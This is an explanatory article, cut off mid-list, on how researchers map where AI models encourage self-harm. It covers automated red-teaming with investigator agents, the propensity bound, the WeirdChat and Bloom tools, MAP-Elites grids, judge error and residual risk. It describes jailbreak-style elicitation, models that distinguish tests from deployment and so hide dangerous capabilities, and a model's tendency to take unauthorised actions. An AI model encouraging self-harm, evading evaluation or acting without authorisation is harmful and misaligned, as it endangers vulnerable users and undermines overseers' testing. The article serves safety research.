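# How far a known harmful AI behaviour extends, and who bears the risk that remains

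## What it means to map a harmful behaviour, and what residual risk is

Mapping a harmful behaviour of an AI model means starting from a situation in which the model has shown it and finding the other situations in which it occurs. Suppose that someone tells a chatbot late at night that they feel worthless, and the chatbot encourages them to hurt themselves. The company behind the chatbot receives the transcript, so it knows what its model did in that conversation, but not whether the model would do the same with a teenager who wants help with a short story, or in Portuguese, or forty messages into a chat that began with homework.

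Finding a harmful behaviour in an AI model raises three questions: where else the model does it, how sure anyone can be of the answer, and who bears the harm when it comes from a case that nobody tested. The terms used to answer them come partly from AI research and partly from the older safety engineering of machines and cars.

### Target model, judge and boundary

The target model is the model a tester examines. The tester sends it an input, which may be a single message or a whole conversation up to the model's next reply, and collects the output. A judge then decides whether the output shows the harmful behaviour. The judge can be a person, a written rubric or a second AI model.

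Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a kind answer nine times and a harmful one the tenth. A tester therefore learns little from one output. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked instead with the elicitation probability: the chance that one sampled output to a given input shows the behaviour. For an input x,

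p(x) = P[B(o) = 1],

where o is an output that the target model produces for x, and B(o) is the judge's verdict, 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. To estimate p(x), the tester samples many outputs to the same input and takes the share that the judge marks 1. The boundary is the dividing line between inputs whose p(x) is above a chosen threshold and inputs whose p(x) is below it.

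Much of mapping a harmful behaviour is a matter of choice, as an invented example shows. A tester samples 100 outputs for each of four inputs and gives all 400 to two judges. The strict judge counts only outright encouragement of self-harm, while the broad judge also counts replies that agree that things are hopeless.

| Input | Estimated p(x), strict judge | Estimated p(x), broad judge |
|---|---|---|
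| A: a direct question about self-harm, as the first message | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| B: the same question after forty messages about loneliness | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| C: the same question, asked on behalf of a character in a story | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| D: a remark about having had a bad week | 0.00 | 0.06 |

With the strict judge and a threshold of 0.05, only the story (C) is on the harmful side. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 adds the long conversation (B). With the broad judge and a threshold of 0.05, B, C and D are all on the harmful side, although the model is the same. The choice of inputs also matters. A tester who never thought of stories, and tried only A, B and D with the strict judge at 0.05, would have found no harmful region.

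Inputs below the threshold can still do harm. Under the broad judge A has a probability of 0.01, so if ten thousand people send it, about a hundred of them get a harmful reply. Jones and colleagues keep a separate measure for this, the aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one of n inputs produces the behaviour when the model answers each of them once:

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)).

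In practice, which responses count as harmful also depends on the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight judges on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under an automated attack. The attack's measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge, while human labellers put it at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. All eight judges rejected 918 responses and accepted 10. They disagreed on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the human labellers had counted as successes. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. On one set of scores from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or higher as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

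### Choosing the dimensions of the map

An engineer testing a braking system can raise the speed by one kilometre per hour and know that the new test is close to the last one. Sentences have no such scale. Software can map them to points in a numerical space, with similar meanings near each other, but a model may still behave differently on neighbouring sentences. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model reworded 309 harmful requests, 25 times each, with no attempt at trickery. The rewordings generally kept the meaning, yet the probability of a harmful output could change by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it went from about one in a million to 0.19 in the worst of the 25 wordings.

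Anyone mapping a harmful behaviour first has to choose which conditions to vary. Obvious candidates are the topic, the wording, the length of the conversation, the model's assigned role (tutor, companion, character in a game) and the tools it can use, such as a web browser or an email account. A tester who varies the topic but always stops after one message will never see a failure that takes forty messages to appear.

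Coverage, the share of a defined set of situations that testing has reached, depends on the same choice. If each of those five dimensions has ten possible values, there are 100,000 combinations. A tester who varies only topic and wording, and tries all hundred pairs, has covered 100% of her own grid but 0.1% of the larger one. A claim of full coverage therefore means little unless it specifies the set of situations. The unexplored region is the rest of the larger grid, where nobody has tested for the behaviour or found it.

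### Three sources of uncertainty

Part of the uncertainty in any map comes from regions that nobody has tested. Even if test inputs perfectly resembled real ones, there would be too few to cover every region. Jones and colleagues contrast evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. Statisticians can put bounds on the failures that a sample of that size has missed, but only for inputs of the kind sampled.

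Measurements of the tested inputs are also noisy. An input with a 0.01 probability of eliciting a harmful output has a 37% chance of producing none in 100 tries, in which case the tester would record a rate of zero. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five models and first took a single output per request, generated by choosing the most likely token at each step. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful output for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 sampled outputs per request, Llama had produced at least one harmful output for 74.0% of the requests and Qwen for 63.9%.

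Those last figures call for some caution because the judge can also err. With 10,000 outputs per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm for about 63% of requests. Angell and colleagues themselves name fallible judges as a source of error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared attack success rates on the small model Gemma-3-1B before and after correcting for the judge's false alarms, and concluded that judge errors inflate the measured rate. Using a panel of judges may not solve the problem. The same paper found that agreement within a panel was not a direct proxy for correctness, and suggests that the judges share the same blind spots. The error may also vary across the map. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports uneven disagreement among model judges, so the boundary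 may be much less clear for some topics than for others.

Risk also remains because future use can differ from the test. Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. They note that data from a trial release can bring the two closer but cannot show how use will change over time. People find new things to do with a chatbot, and companies connect it to new tools. The model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could escape detection before release. Sampling ten times as many outputs from the same inputs reduces measurement noise but does not remove these differences between testing and use.

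### Residual risk

After mapping a behaviour as far as time and money allow, a developer changes the model or product in a way that should stop the behaviour, and perhaps adds filters or warnings. Safety engineers call the risk that is left residual risk. The standard definition comes from *Safety aspects* (Guide 51, 2014), which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for committees that draft safety standards. The guide defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk reduction measures have been implemented", and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The term has since entered European Union law on AI.

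On this definition, every product carries some residual risk, and safety means freedom from risk that is not tolerable. What counts as tolerable depends on the context and on society's current values. Guide 51 discourages describing products as "safe" because the public takes the word to mean protection from all hazards, while engineers mean protection from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm. A chatbot developer could repair both of the harmful regions it knows about and call the product safe in the engineers' sense while a third region remains untested.

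Guide 51 narrows this gap by requiring designers to look also for hazards they could reasonably foresee, including those from foreseeable misuse, which is use that the supplier did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour. Designers will still miss some hazards. The IADC Lexicon, a glossary for the drilling industry, reproduces a note from another ISO vocabulary, Guide 73, that residual risk can contain unidentified risk. Residual risk thus includes both harm that the developer knows about and has accepted and harm that it has never seen. The developer can measure the known part, but has to reason about the unseen part from whatever it did test.

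Guide 51 also ranks the ways of reducing risk, with inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Design comes first because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. Information must not replace the other two. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalents are probably retraining the model, filtering its outputs and showing a warning under the text box.

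### Known and unknown, safe and hazardous

Guide 51 covers products of every kind. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) is a more specific standard for cars with automated functions, and it addresses hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, an emergency braking system may mistake a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brake hard. A chatbot that encourages self-harm is a similar case, because no part of it has malfunctioned in the way that a wire or a sensor does.

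The standard divides driving situations into four areas, according to whether the engineers know of a situation and whether it causes hazardous behaviour. Testing moves situations from unknown to known, and changes to the system make known hazardous situations less likely to end in hazardous behaviour. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that engineers must evaluate the risk from known situations explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. They also warn that in the usual diagram of the four areas, the size of an area represents the number of situations in it, not the risk. One hazardous situation that thousands of drivers meet every day can carry more risk than a hundred that almost never occur. Manufacturers must also set up field monitoring before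 release, since hazards that nobody had identified may appear on the road.

The standard abbreviates "safety of the intended functionality" to SOTIF. According to the literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), it offers sixteen methods for evaluating residual risk but no way to determine how large the hazardous set is. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that the approach presumes engineers can write complete enough specifications before deployment.

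Both objections are stronger for chatbots. A carmaker can restrict a function to its operational design domain, the conditions engineers designed it for, such as motorways. A general chatbot accepts any text users type. Each situation it faces also has an elicitation probability rather than a safe or hazardous label, so someone has to choose a judge and a threshold before the four-way division applies.

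### Developer, deployer, user and outsider

The developer (the "provider" in EU law) trains and releases the model. It can sample thousands of outputs, inspect the training data and change the model itself, and it alone may know which regions it tested and which it skipped. It often can't see the products that other companies build on the model.

A deployer uses the model in a product, service or organisation, such as a firm that sells a companion app or a hospital that drafts letters with the model. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. A deployer knows its customers and its tools. It can rewrite the model's instructions, add filters, check users' ages or withdraw the product, but it usually cannot retrain the model, and it may know only as much about the developer's tests as the developer has published.

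The user gives the system its inputs. Users know things that nobody else in the chain does, such as their own age or state of mind, but each sees only their own conversations. Engineers assign users a share of the work of reducing risk. Electropedia (2013), an online vocabulary of electrical engineering, distinguishes the residual risk after the designer's protective measures from the residual risk after the user's. Users differ in how well they can protect themselves, and a person in crisis is poorly placed to do so. Guide 51 singles out vulnerable consumers, people at greater risk because of age, literacy, health or lack of access to safety information, and notes that they are often unable to understand the hazard.

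ISO's definition of misuse in cars includes a driver falling asleep while supervising an automated system, but excludes deliberately altering the system or using it with intent to cause harm. Chatbot developers cannot use the same definition, because some of their users intend to cause harm, and the person harmed may be someone other than the user.

An outsider is someone who did not build, deploy or use the system. Guide 51 tells designers to identify "others affected by the product" along with its likely users. Outsiders can do very little to protect themselves. For example, a woman whose photograph a stranger uploads to an image generator has seen no test results or warning and has no settings to change. She may first hear of the model when the altered picture reaches her.

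## Searching from a described behaviour: encouragement of self-harm in open-weight models

A developer that has one transcript of its chatbot encouraging self-harm can describe the behaviour in a sentence and look for other prompts that lead to it. People searching by hand have found many surprising behaviours, but the work is slow and expensive. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains a second language model, the investigator, to write the prompts. Transluce has searched for encouragement of self-harm in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A tester who has the parameters can compute how probable any particular output is, including outputs the model has never produced.

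### From a description to a prompt

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, began with an easier task, finding a prompt that makes the target model produce one exact piece of text. Getting a response from a prompt only requires running the model, but finding a prompt that produces a given response is much harder because nobody can try every possible prompt. The team therefore took prompts from existing datasets, recorded the target model's most likely response to each, and trained the investigator to predict the prompt from the response. Given a passage about teaching strategies, this reverse model tends to write prompts about education, though these may not make the target model likely to produce that exact passage.

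The next stage is reinforcement learning, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). The investigator writes several prompts for the same text and is trained to favour whichever prompt in a pair makes the text more probable under the target model. In a test on 4,096 pieces of ordinary text, DPO raised the average score from −1.23 to −0.92 (the score is a log-probability, so closer to zero is better). The prompts also became less varied, with entropy falling from 0.90 to 0.40. Some investigators mostly asked the target model to repeat the text back. Such prompts succeed, but a developer learns very little from them about how an ordinary conversation could go wrong.

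To find other kinds of prompt, Li and colleagues trained a new investigator in each round and penalised it for writing what the earlier ones would have written. The method is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation procedure from 1956. For a prompt x and a wanted text y, the reward becomes

log p(y|x) − λ log p_old(x|y),

where p(y|x) is the probability that the target model produces y, p_old(x|y) is the probability that the mixture of earlier investigators writes x, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Once the first round has settled on repetition, a repetition prompt has a high p_old and loses reward. The second investigator has to try something else, such as a heading or some background facts from which the text follows naturally. A separate term keeps the prompts fluent, since earlier search methods often produced gibberish. After four rounds the combined investigators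 had an entropy of 1.43, and their best prompts scored −0.53, against −0.62 for the best prompts from DPO alone.

A description such as "the response encourages the user to harm themselves" doesn't specify the exact text a prompt should produce, so Li and colleagues use two steps. One model learns to write responses that a judge accepts as fitting the description, and the investigator then searches for prompts that lead to those responses. An earlier version that went straight from the description to the prompt did much worse.

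The investigator found a working prompt against Llama-3.1 8B for each of the 50 requests in a subset of AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Its prompts succeeded for 98% of the requests against the larger Llama-3.3 70B, 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and at most 28% against GPT-4o. The success rate was 85% for descriptions of factual errors and 81% for odd behaviours taken from a psychiatric diagnostic manual.

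These figures measure how well the search worked, and they come from models that newer ones have long since replaced. A description counted as a success if any one of 25 prompts worked, so users could rarely encounter a behaviour even with an 85% success rate. The reverse model had already reached 82% and 76% on the two sets of descriptions before any reinforcement learning, so the later stages added only a few points there. Llama-3.1 8B was both the target model and the judge for those two sets, so it is unclear how many of the successes a person would have accepted.

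### The propensity bound

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly show nothing in 50 samples, so it receives the same reward as one that never works. In 2025, Transluce addressed this with the propensity bound (PRBO), a lower bound on the elicitation probability that testers can compute without waiting for the target model to misbehave. According to *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), the tester samples responses from a modified version of the target model that shows the behaviour more readily, then adjusts for how likely the original model would have been to produce them.

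The bound follows from two steps of probability theory. Let B be the set of outputs that the judge counts as showing the behaviour, so that p(B|x) is the elicitation probability of the input x. Let q(y|x) be the probability that the modified model, called the proposal, produces the output y, and suppose that it produces only outputs in B. Then

p(B|x) = sum of p(y|x) over all y in B
≥ sum of q(y|x) × [p(y|x) / q(y|x)] over all y that q can produce.

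The second line multiplies and divides each term by q. It can be smaller than the first because it leaves out any harmful outputs that the proposal never produces. It is also an average, namely the average of the ratio p/q over outputs drawn from the proposal (importance sampling uses the same ratio to estimate the probability itself). The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality, so

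log p(B|x) ≥ average under q of [log p(y|x) − log q(y|x)].

Natural logarithms are measured in nats. If the sampled outputs are on average 9.2 nats less likely under the target model than under the proposal, the right-hand side is −9.2, so the elicitation probability is at least e^(−9.2), or about 1 in 10,000.

Transluce's bound covers both how often responses fit the description and how strongly, according to a summary on *3b1b Talent*, a careers page run by the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown. The derivation above extends to strength if the judge gives each output a score s(y) between 0 and 1. Adding log s(y) inside the brackets then gives a lower bound on the logarithm of the average score.

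Transluce's investigators used the bound to guide a search of DeepSeek-V3 and models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 4 and Qwen 2.5 families. They found that some of these models encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

The bound can show that a behaviour is present but never that it is absent. If a model has two possible harmful replies to an input, with probabilities of 0.0099 and 0.0001, the elicitation probability is 0.01. A proposal that always gives the rarer reply yields a bound of 0.0001, a hundred times too low. One that always gives the more common reply yields 0.0099, and one that mixes the two 99 to 1, as the target model does, yields exactly 0.01. The tester cannot tell from the calculation which kind of proposal she has, so a bound of one in ten billion could mean that the input is safe or that the proposal is poor.

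The investigator may also never try the inputs that trigger the behaviour. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* raises this objection to every method that relies on finding bad inputs, since there may be too many possible inputs to search well enough to catch every catastrophic failure. A long search that finds nothing is some evidence of safety, but how much depends on how good the searcher is at finding failures that exist.

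Even a high bound depends on certain conditions. If the proposal produces some harmless outputs, the formula bounds the probability of a larger set of replies that includes them. Testers also compute the average from a limited number of samples, so the estimate can be too high by chance. The bound also depends on which replies the judge assigns to B.

### WeirdChat and the rubric that counted ice

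Researchers at Transluce and their colleagues have since extended the search to newer models and many more behaviours. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), released in July, catalogues over 1,300 behavioural patterns, with more than 175,000 annotated transcripts from six open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of Qwen3.6. The researchers used two search methods. One uses the model's internals to evolve prompts towards a behaviour, and the other generates and tests many prompts without using the internals. Both looked only for behaviour that a single message can produce, so the catalogue leaves out failures that appear only over a longer conversation.

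Some of the patterns are fairly harmless, such as making up the user's name or answering an English question in Russian, but others are dangerous. Nemotron 3 Ultra recommended self-injury to someone who had asked for a ritual to seal a friendship. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B encouraged suicide in a user whose medical bills were draining the family's savings. Neither user had mentioned self-harm, so a test set made up of direct questions about it would have missed both cases. The Qwen reply also included a crisis line number, so a judge checking only for that would have passed it.

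After finding a harmful output, the researchers grouped similar prompts and sampled many new responses to estimate how often each pattern occurs. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of responses and others consistently. The new samples are necessary because a search keeps the prompts that happened to work. If a tester tries a thousand prompts once each, and each has a 1% chance of producing the behaviour, about ten will produce it. Judged by that single response, each of the ten would seem to produce the behaviour every time, so the tester has to sample more responses to find the 1% rate.

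The resampled rates still cover only prompts that a search selected for eliciting bad responses. They cannot be combined to give the share of real conversations that go wrong, because the catalogue doesn't record how often people send such messages. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search instead for kinds of question broad enough to turn up in real use.

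Gemma 4 31B was the judge in WeirdChat, using a rubric of yes-or-no questions. The first rubric for self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as a harmful recommendation. A human reader might make an allowance for such a case, but an automated search favours whatever the judge scores highly. Chowdhury and colleagues found that searches often exploit gaps in a rubric, especially when the real behaviour is hard to elicit.

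This problem is worse when the real behaviour is rare. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one prompt in 100,000 leads to real encouragement of self-harm, while one in 1,000 leads to advice about ice. Under the first rubric, a random search collects about a hundred ice replies for every real case. Reinforcement learning would then reward the investigator for the ice replies, training it to get more of them. The tester would end up with a high success rate and detailed knowledge of which prompts produce harmless advice.

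To repair the rubrics, people read the transcripts the search had found and labelled whether each one showed the behaviour. Where the judge disagreed with them, a language model revised the rubric to match the human labels. The process continued until the judge consistently agreed with those labels. Li and colleagues had guarded against a similar problem in their AdvBench tests. The investigator's target there was a response that opened by agreeing to the request, so they added a judge to the reward to check that what followed was harmful.

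Correcting a rubric, like switching judges, changes which responses count as encouraging self-harm. An automated search is also likely to find responses that are scored wrongly because of flaws in the rubric before it finds ones in which the model actually encourages self-harm.

Rubrics that are too broad are probably easier to fix this way than rubrics that are too narrow. Human readers see the many false alarms that a broad rubric produces, but they see fewer of the cases that a narrow rubric misses, because the search is not rewarded for finding them. If the first draft had covered only explicit instructions to self-harm, the search would have been less likely to surface a reply that merely agreed with a user that life was not worth living.

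### Bloom and the effect of a stronger search

A developer also needs to know how common a behaviour is across many situations. Anthropic's open-source tool Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) starts from a written description of a behaviour and produces an elicitation rate. A language model first reads the description, along with any example transcripts, and writes an account of what to look for. It then invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. In each scenario, it holds a conversation with the target model, playing the user and simulating any tools. Finally, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the elicitation rate is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. This rate is an average over the scenarios the tool invented, unlike an elicitation probability, which applies to a single input.

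Nobody knows the true rate of most behaviours, so Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom on models with known quirks. They instructed models to behave in ten odd ways, such as flattering the user, and compared each with the same model without the instruction. Bloom separated the two in nine cases out of ten. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. The judge, Claude Opus 4.1, also did reasonably well, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between its scores and human scores on 40 transcripts.

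The rates varied considerably with the model that ran the conversations. Gupta and colleagues tried four models in that role, keeping the scenarios and the judge the same. One quirk was growing more cheerful as the conversation went on. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the altered model scored only about one point higher than the ordinary one, compared with about six points higher when the other models ran them. A tester who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk was barely present.

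Changing the settings also reordered the models. In a test of whether four Claude models favour themselves when they are supposed to judge neutrally, the researchers varied the number of example transcripts, the length of the conversation and the amount of reasoning by the evaluator. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. W was 0.66 when they varied the examples, 0.63 when they varied the length and 0.38 when they varied the reasoning. These values are rough because there were only four models to rank. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias under nearly every setting, but the order of the other three changed. Gupta and colleagues recommend that anyone who cites a Bloom rate also report the configuration used to produce it.

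BLOOM-WILT, a 2026 extension of Bloom, strengthens the search in two ways. The model running the conversation revises its strategy between attempts based on earlier scores. The software also steers the target model's word choice towards the behaviour, while ruling out words the unmodified model would be very unlikely to use. In tests on four small models and eight behaviours, the stronger search beat the baseline in 30 of 32 combinations and overturned the earlier safety ranking of the models. For encouragement of self-harm in Qwen3.5-4B, it raised the average score from 51% to 100% of the maximum with the same amount of computing.

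The 100% is an average of the judge's scores over 100 invented scenarios, in which the software pushed Qwen3.5-4B towards encouraging self-harm while it was answering. The unmodified model would on average have given the chosen words at least as high a probability as those in the baseline transcripts, so the replies are plausible for it, but they could still be rare. The scenarios were also sometimes contrived, and each conversation ran for only three turns, so neither the 51% nor the 100% is an estimate of what users would encounter.

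The change in ranking is harder to dismiss, because people use rankings to choose between models. Suppose model A gives a harmful reply to about 1% of messages of every kind, while model B almost never does except in one narrow kind of conversation, where it does so 90% of the time. A weak search that tries a hundred ordinary scenarios will probably rank A as more dangerous. A stronger search that keeps adapting may find the conversations in which B fails and reverse the order. Each ranking is correct for the inputs its search tried. Which model does more harm depends on how often real users have such conversations, which neither search measures.

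One way to judge an investigator agent is to give it models with known faults. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with implanted behaviours, and an agent tries to discover what is wrong with each. The agent's success varied with its tools and with how the models were trained. The more reliably an agent finds implanted faults, the stronger the evidence that a model has no fault when the agent fails to find one, though real faults may be harder to find than implanted ones.

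Even when a rate depends on the searcher, testers can use it to compare a model before and after a fix if they keep the searcher and its settings the same. However, the comparison can overstate how well the fix worked. If a developer retrains the model on the transcripts that Bloom produced, Bloom's rate may fall close to zero while a stronger search still finds the behaviour elsewhere. A deployer that sees the low rate but not the settings cannot tell whether the model is safe or the search was weak, and may take on residual risk without knowing it.

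It may be easier to establish what makes a behaviour more likely than to measure its absolute rate. In *Propensity Inference*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues vary 12 features of a model's environment and estimate how much each one changes the model's tendency to take unauthorised actions. They include explicit safeguards against circular analysis. In a search for encouragement of self-harm, an analysis would be circular if the tester kept only the prompts that had produced a harmful reply and then used those same replies to calculate how often the model gives one.

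## Drawing the region: a grid of prompts and a search over kinds of question

An investigator model produces a list of individual prompts. A developer planning a fix also needs to know which other messages lead to the same behaviour, and where it stops. The simplest way to map this region from the list is to group the failures afterwards. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes an early search in which one language model wrote test questions for another. The search found tens of thousands of failures, but the paper gives no guarantee that such a search will find every critical oversight.

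Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, grouped attack questions by their meaning and by how harmful the replies were. The resulting regions cut across the team's predefined categories, such as violence and deception, so a developer who worked on one category at a time could fix part of a region and leave the rest. The regions probably also differ between models, since the highest correlation between any two models in how harmfully they answered the same questions was 0.26.

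Clustering can only group questions that somebody has already asked. In two projects from 2026, researchers searched for the region itself, representing it as cells on a grid in one project and as plain descriptions of a kind of question in the other.

### Filling the grid

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) places prompts on a two-dimensional map. The horizontal axis runs from a direct request (0) to a metaphor or hypothetical scenario (1). The vertical axis measures how much authority the prompt's writer claims, from none (0) to that of an administrator (1). Dividing each axis into 25 steps gives 625 cells.

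The team filled the cells with MAP-Elites, an algorithm from 2015 that looks for many different solutions instead of a single best one. The search starts with 100 seed prompts covering ten kinds of harm, including violence, self-harm, fraud and malware. A language model assigns each prompt a position on the map. The target model answers the prompt, and two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, score the answer from 0 to 1 for each kind of harm. The highest of the ten scores becomes the prompt's score.

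The software then runs 15,000 rounds of changing and scoring prompts. In each round it picks a filled cell at random and alters the prompt stored there. Half the time it makes the prompt more or less indirect, or raises or lowers the claimed authority. Otherwise it may paraphrase the prompt, swap some nouns or combine it with another prompt. The new prompt gets its own position, answer and score. If it lands in an empty cell, it can stay there. If the cell already holds a prompt, the software keeps only the one with the higher score.

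The search spreads out because prompts compete only with others in the same cell. Suppose a direct request scores 0.8 and a more metaphorical version scores 0.3. An ordinary search for the most harmful reply would drop the metaphorical version. MAP-Elites keeps it because the two prompts belong in different cells, and later rounds can build on it.

Munshi and colleagues call a cell unsafe if its score is above 0.5. They mapped three models in full. The last column below is worked out from their counts.

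| Target model | Filled cells | Unsafe cells | Unsafe share of filled cells | Possible unsafe share of the whole grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 94% | 59% to 96% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64% | 23% to 87% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 28% |

Llama-3-8B failed in almost every area the search covered. The map of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is patchier. Its unsafe cells are mostly among direct requests that claim little or moderate authority. There is another unsafe band at the very top of the authority scale, with safe cells scattered between the unsafe ones.

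### What the empty cells allow

The search left 398 cells of the GPT-OSS-20B grid empty. If all of them are safe, the model is unsafe in 146 of 625 cells, or 23% of the grid. If all of them are unsafe, the figure is 544 of 625, or 87%. With U unsafe cells, E empty cells and N cells altogether,

U/N ≤ unsafe share of the grid ≤ (U + E)/N.

The two ends of the range are E/N apart, which is 1 minus the coverage. Coverage of 36% therefore leaves a range 64 percentage points wide, whatever the search found in the cells it filled. GPT-5-Mini has no unsafe cells among the 452 filled, but another 173 are empty, so the model could still be unsafe in up to 28% of the grid.

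Anyone who wants a narrower range has to assume something about the empty cells. Munshi and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates each empty cell from the filled ones around it and gives a margin of uncertainty. These estimates are reliable only if neighbouring cells behave alike, but on the GPT-OSS-20B map small changes to a prompt could flip the result.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, found a similar sensitivity in a milder setting, where a failure was a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They reworded questions that Qwen3-32B had answered correctly and presented the answer options in four orders. Thirty-two rewordings led to a wrong answer in at least one order. Of those, 28 did so in only one order and none did so in all four. A tester who tried each of the 32 in one randomly chosen order would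 have caught about nine on average. The experiment measured wrong answers rather than harmful ones, but it suggests that a safe result in one cell of the grid does not establish that the neighbouring cell is safe.

The upper bound also assumes that a filled cell is safe if none of the prompts the search tried there scored above 0.5, though a better search might find one that does. Munshi and colleagues also ran PAIR, a method in which an attacking model keeps revising a prompt in response to the target model's replies. With the same budget of 15,000 queries, PAIR filled 395 cells of the GPT-OSS-20B grid, far more than MAP-Elites, but found only 73 unsafe ones. Its results alone would put the unsafe share between 12% and 48%. PAIR either never reached or recorded as safe at least 73 of the 146 cells that MAP-Elites had found unsafe. The lower bound of 23% is therefore more reliable than either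 upper bound, provided that the judges were right about those 146 cells.

Some of the empty cells may also have been tested. In another experiment, Munshi and colleagues dropped the MAP-Elites search and scored random prompts. These filled 33 cells for Llama-3-8B, 31 for GPT-5-Mini and only 5 for GPT-OSS-20B. A prompt's position on the map doesn't depend on which model answers it, so random prompts should have filled roughly the same number of cells for each model. The counts probably differ because prompts that drew harmless replies were often left off the map. The published settings include a quality threshold of 0.05 for empty cells, which appears to be the minimum score a prompt needs to fill one.

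If so, the model behaved well in some of the blank cells on the GPT-OSS-20B map, and the true unsafe share is closer to 23% than the range suggests. The search never reached other blank cells. A developer needs to tell the two kinds apart, because only the second is unexplored. Recording the number of prompts tried in each cell would be enough to do this.

Coverage depends on the size of the cells as well as the choice of dimensions. Making the grid coarser raises coverage without any new tests, and if the grid has only one cell, a single prompt gives 100% coverage.

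### What a filled cell contains

Munshi and colleagues chose indirectness and claimed authority as the two axes, and left out topic. If a prompt about self-harm and a prompt about malware are equally indirect and claim the same authority, they belong in the same cell, and the search keeps only the higher-scoring one. An unsafe cell therefore records one bad reply on one of ten topics. A developer could not use this map to find out how far encouragement of self-harm extends. She could run the search again with self-harm as the only topic, or add topic as a third axis. With ten topics, the third axis would make 6,250 cells, and 15,000 rounds would average fewer than three per cell.

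Keeping the highest score in each cell also keeps the judges' false alarms. On the original grid, which averaged 24 rounds per cell, a 2% false-alarm rate per round would give an entirely harmless cell about a 38% chance of being marked unsafe. The choice of judge also changed the map. When Munshi and colleagues replaced the ten-category score with a single score for toxic language, the number of unsafe cells fell from 370 to 288 for Llama-3-8B and from 146 to 103 for GPT-OSS-20B.

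No score for GPT-5-Mini is above 0.50, which Munshi and colleagues take as a sign of a stronger alignment mechanism. But the scores average 0.47, so most of them must be close to 0.50. With a cutoff of 0.4, at least 70% of the filled cells would have counted as unsafe, and GPT-5-Mini's map would have gone from the cleanest of the three to one of the worst.

The ceiling may come from the scoring formula. The published settings give equal weight to the judges' safe-or-unsafe votes and their probability scores, so a reply that both judges voted safe could not score above 0.50. For such replies, an average of 0.47 would mean that the judges put the probability of harm at about 94%. That makes little sense unless the number was their confidence in the verdict. In that case, a plain refusal would score nearly 0.5, and high scores on the map would reflect the judges' confidence that the model had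 behaved safely. This is an inference from the settings, and reading a few dozen of the replies would settle it.

One search may not be enough either. Munshi and colleagues also ran three smaller searches, of 3,000 queries each, on each of five more models. Mistral Large 3 averaged 146 unsafe cells with a standard deviation of 77, and Llama 4 Maverick averaged 128 with a standard deviation of 84, so their order could easily reverse. The counts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 varied by less than two cells. All the searches used single messages, so the maps, like WeirdChat, leave out longer conversations.

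### Whether rewriting the prompts could clear the map

One possible fix is a rewriter, software that rephrases each incoming prompt before the target model receives it. Munshi and colleagues claim that no such fix can erase the unsafe regions unless it makes abrupt changes or spoils harmless prompts. They support the claim with a theorem that makes three assumptions:

- The harm score changes gradually. If two prompts are a distance d apart, their scores differ by at most L × d.
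- The rewriter is gradual too. Two prompts a distance d apart end up at most K × d apart.
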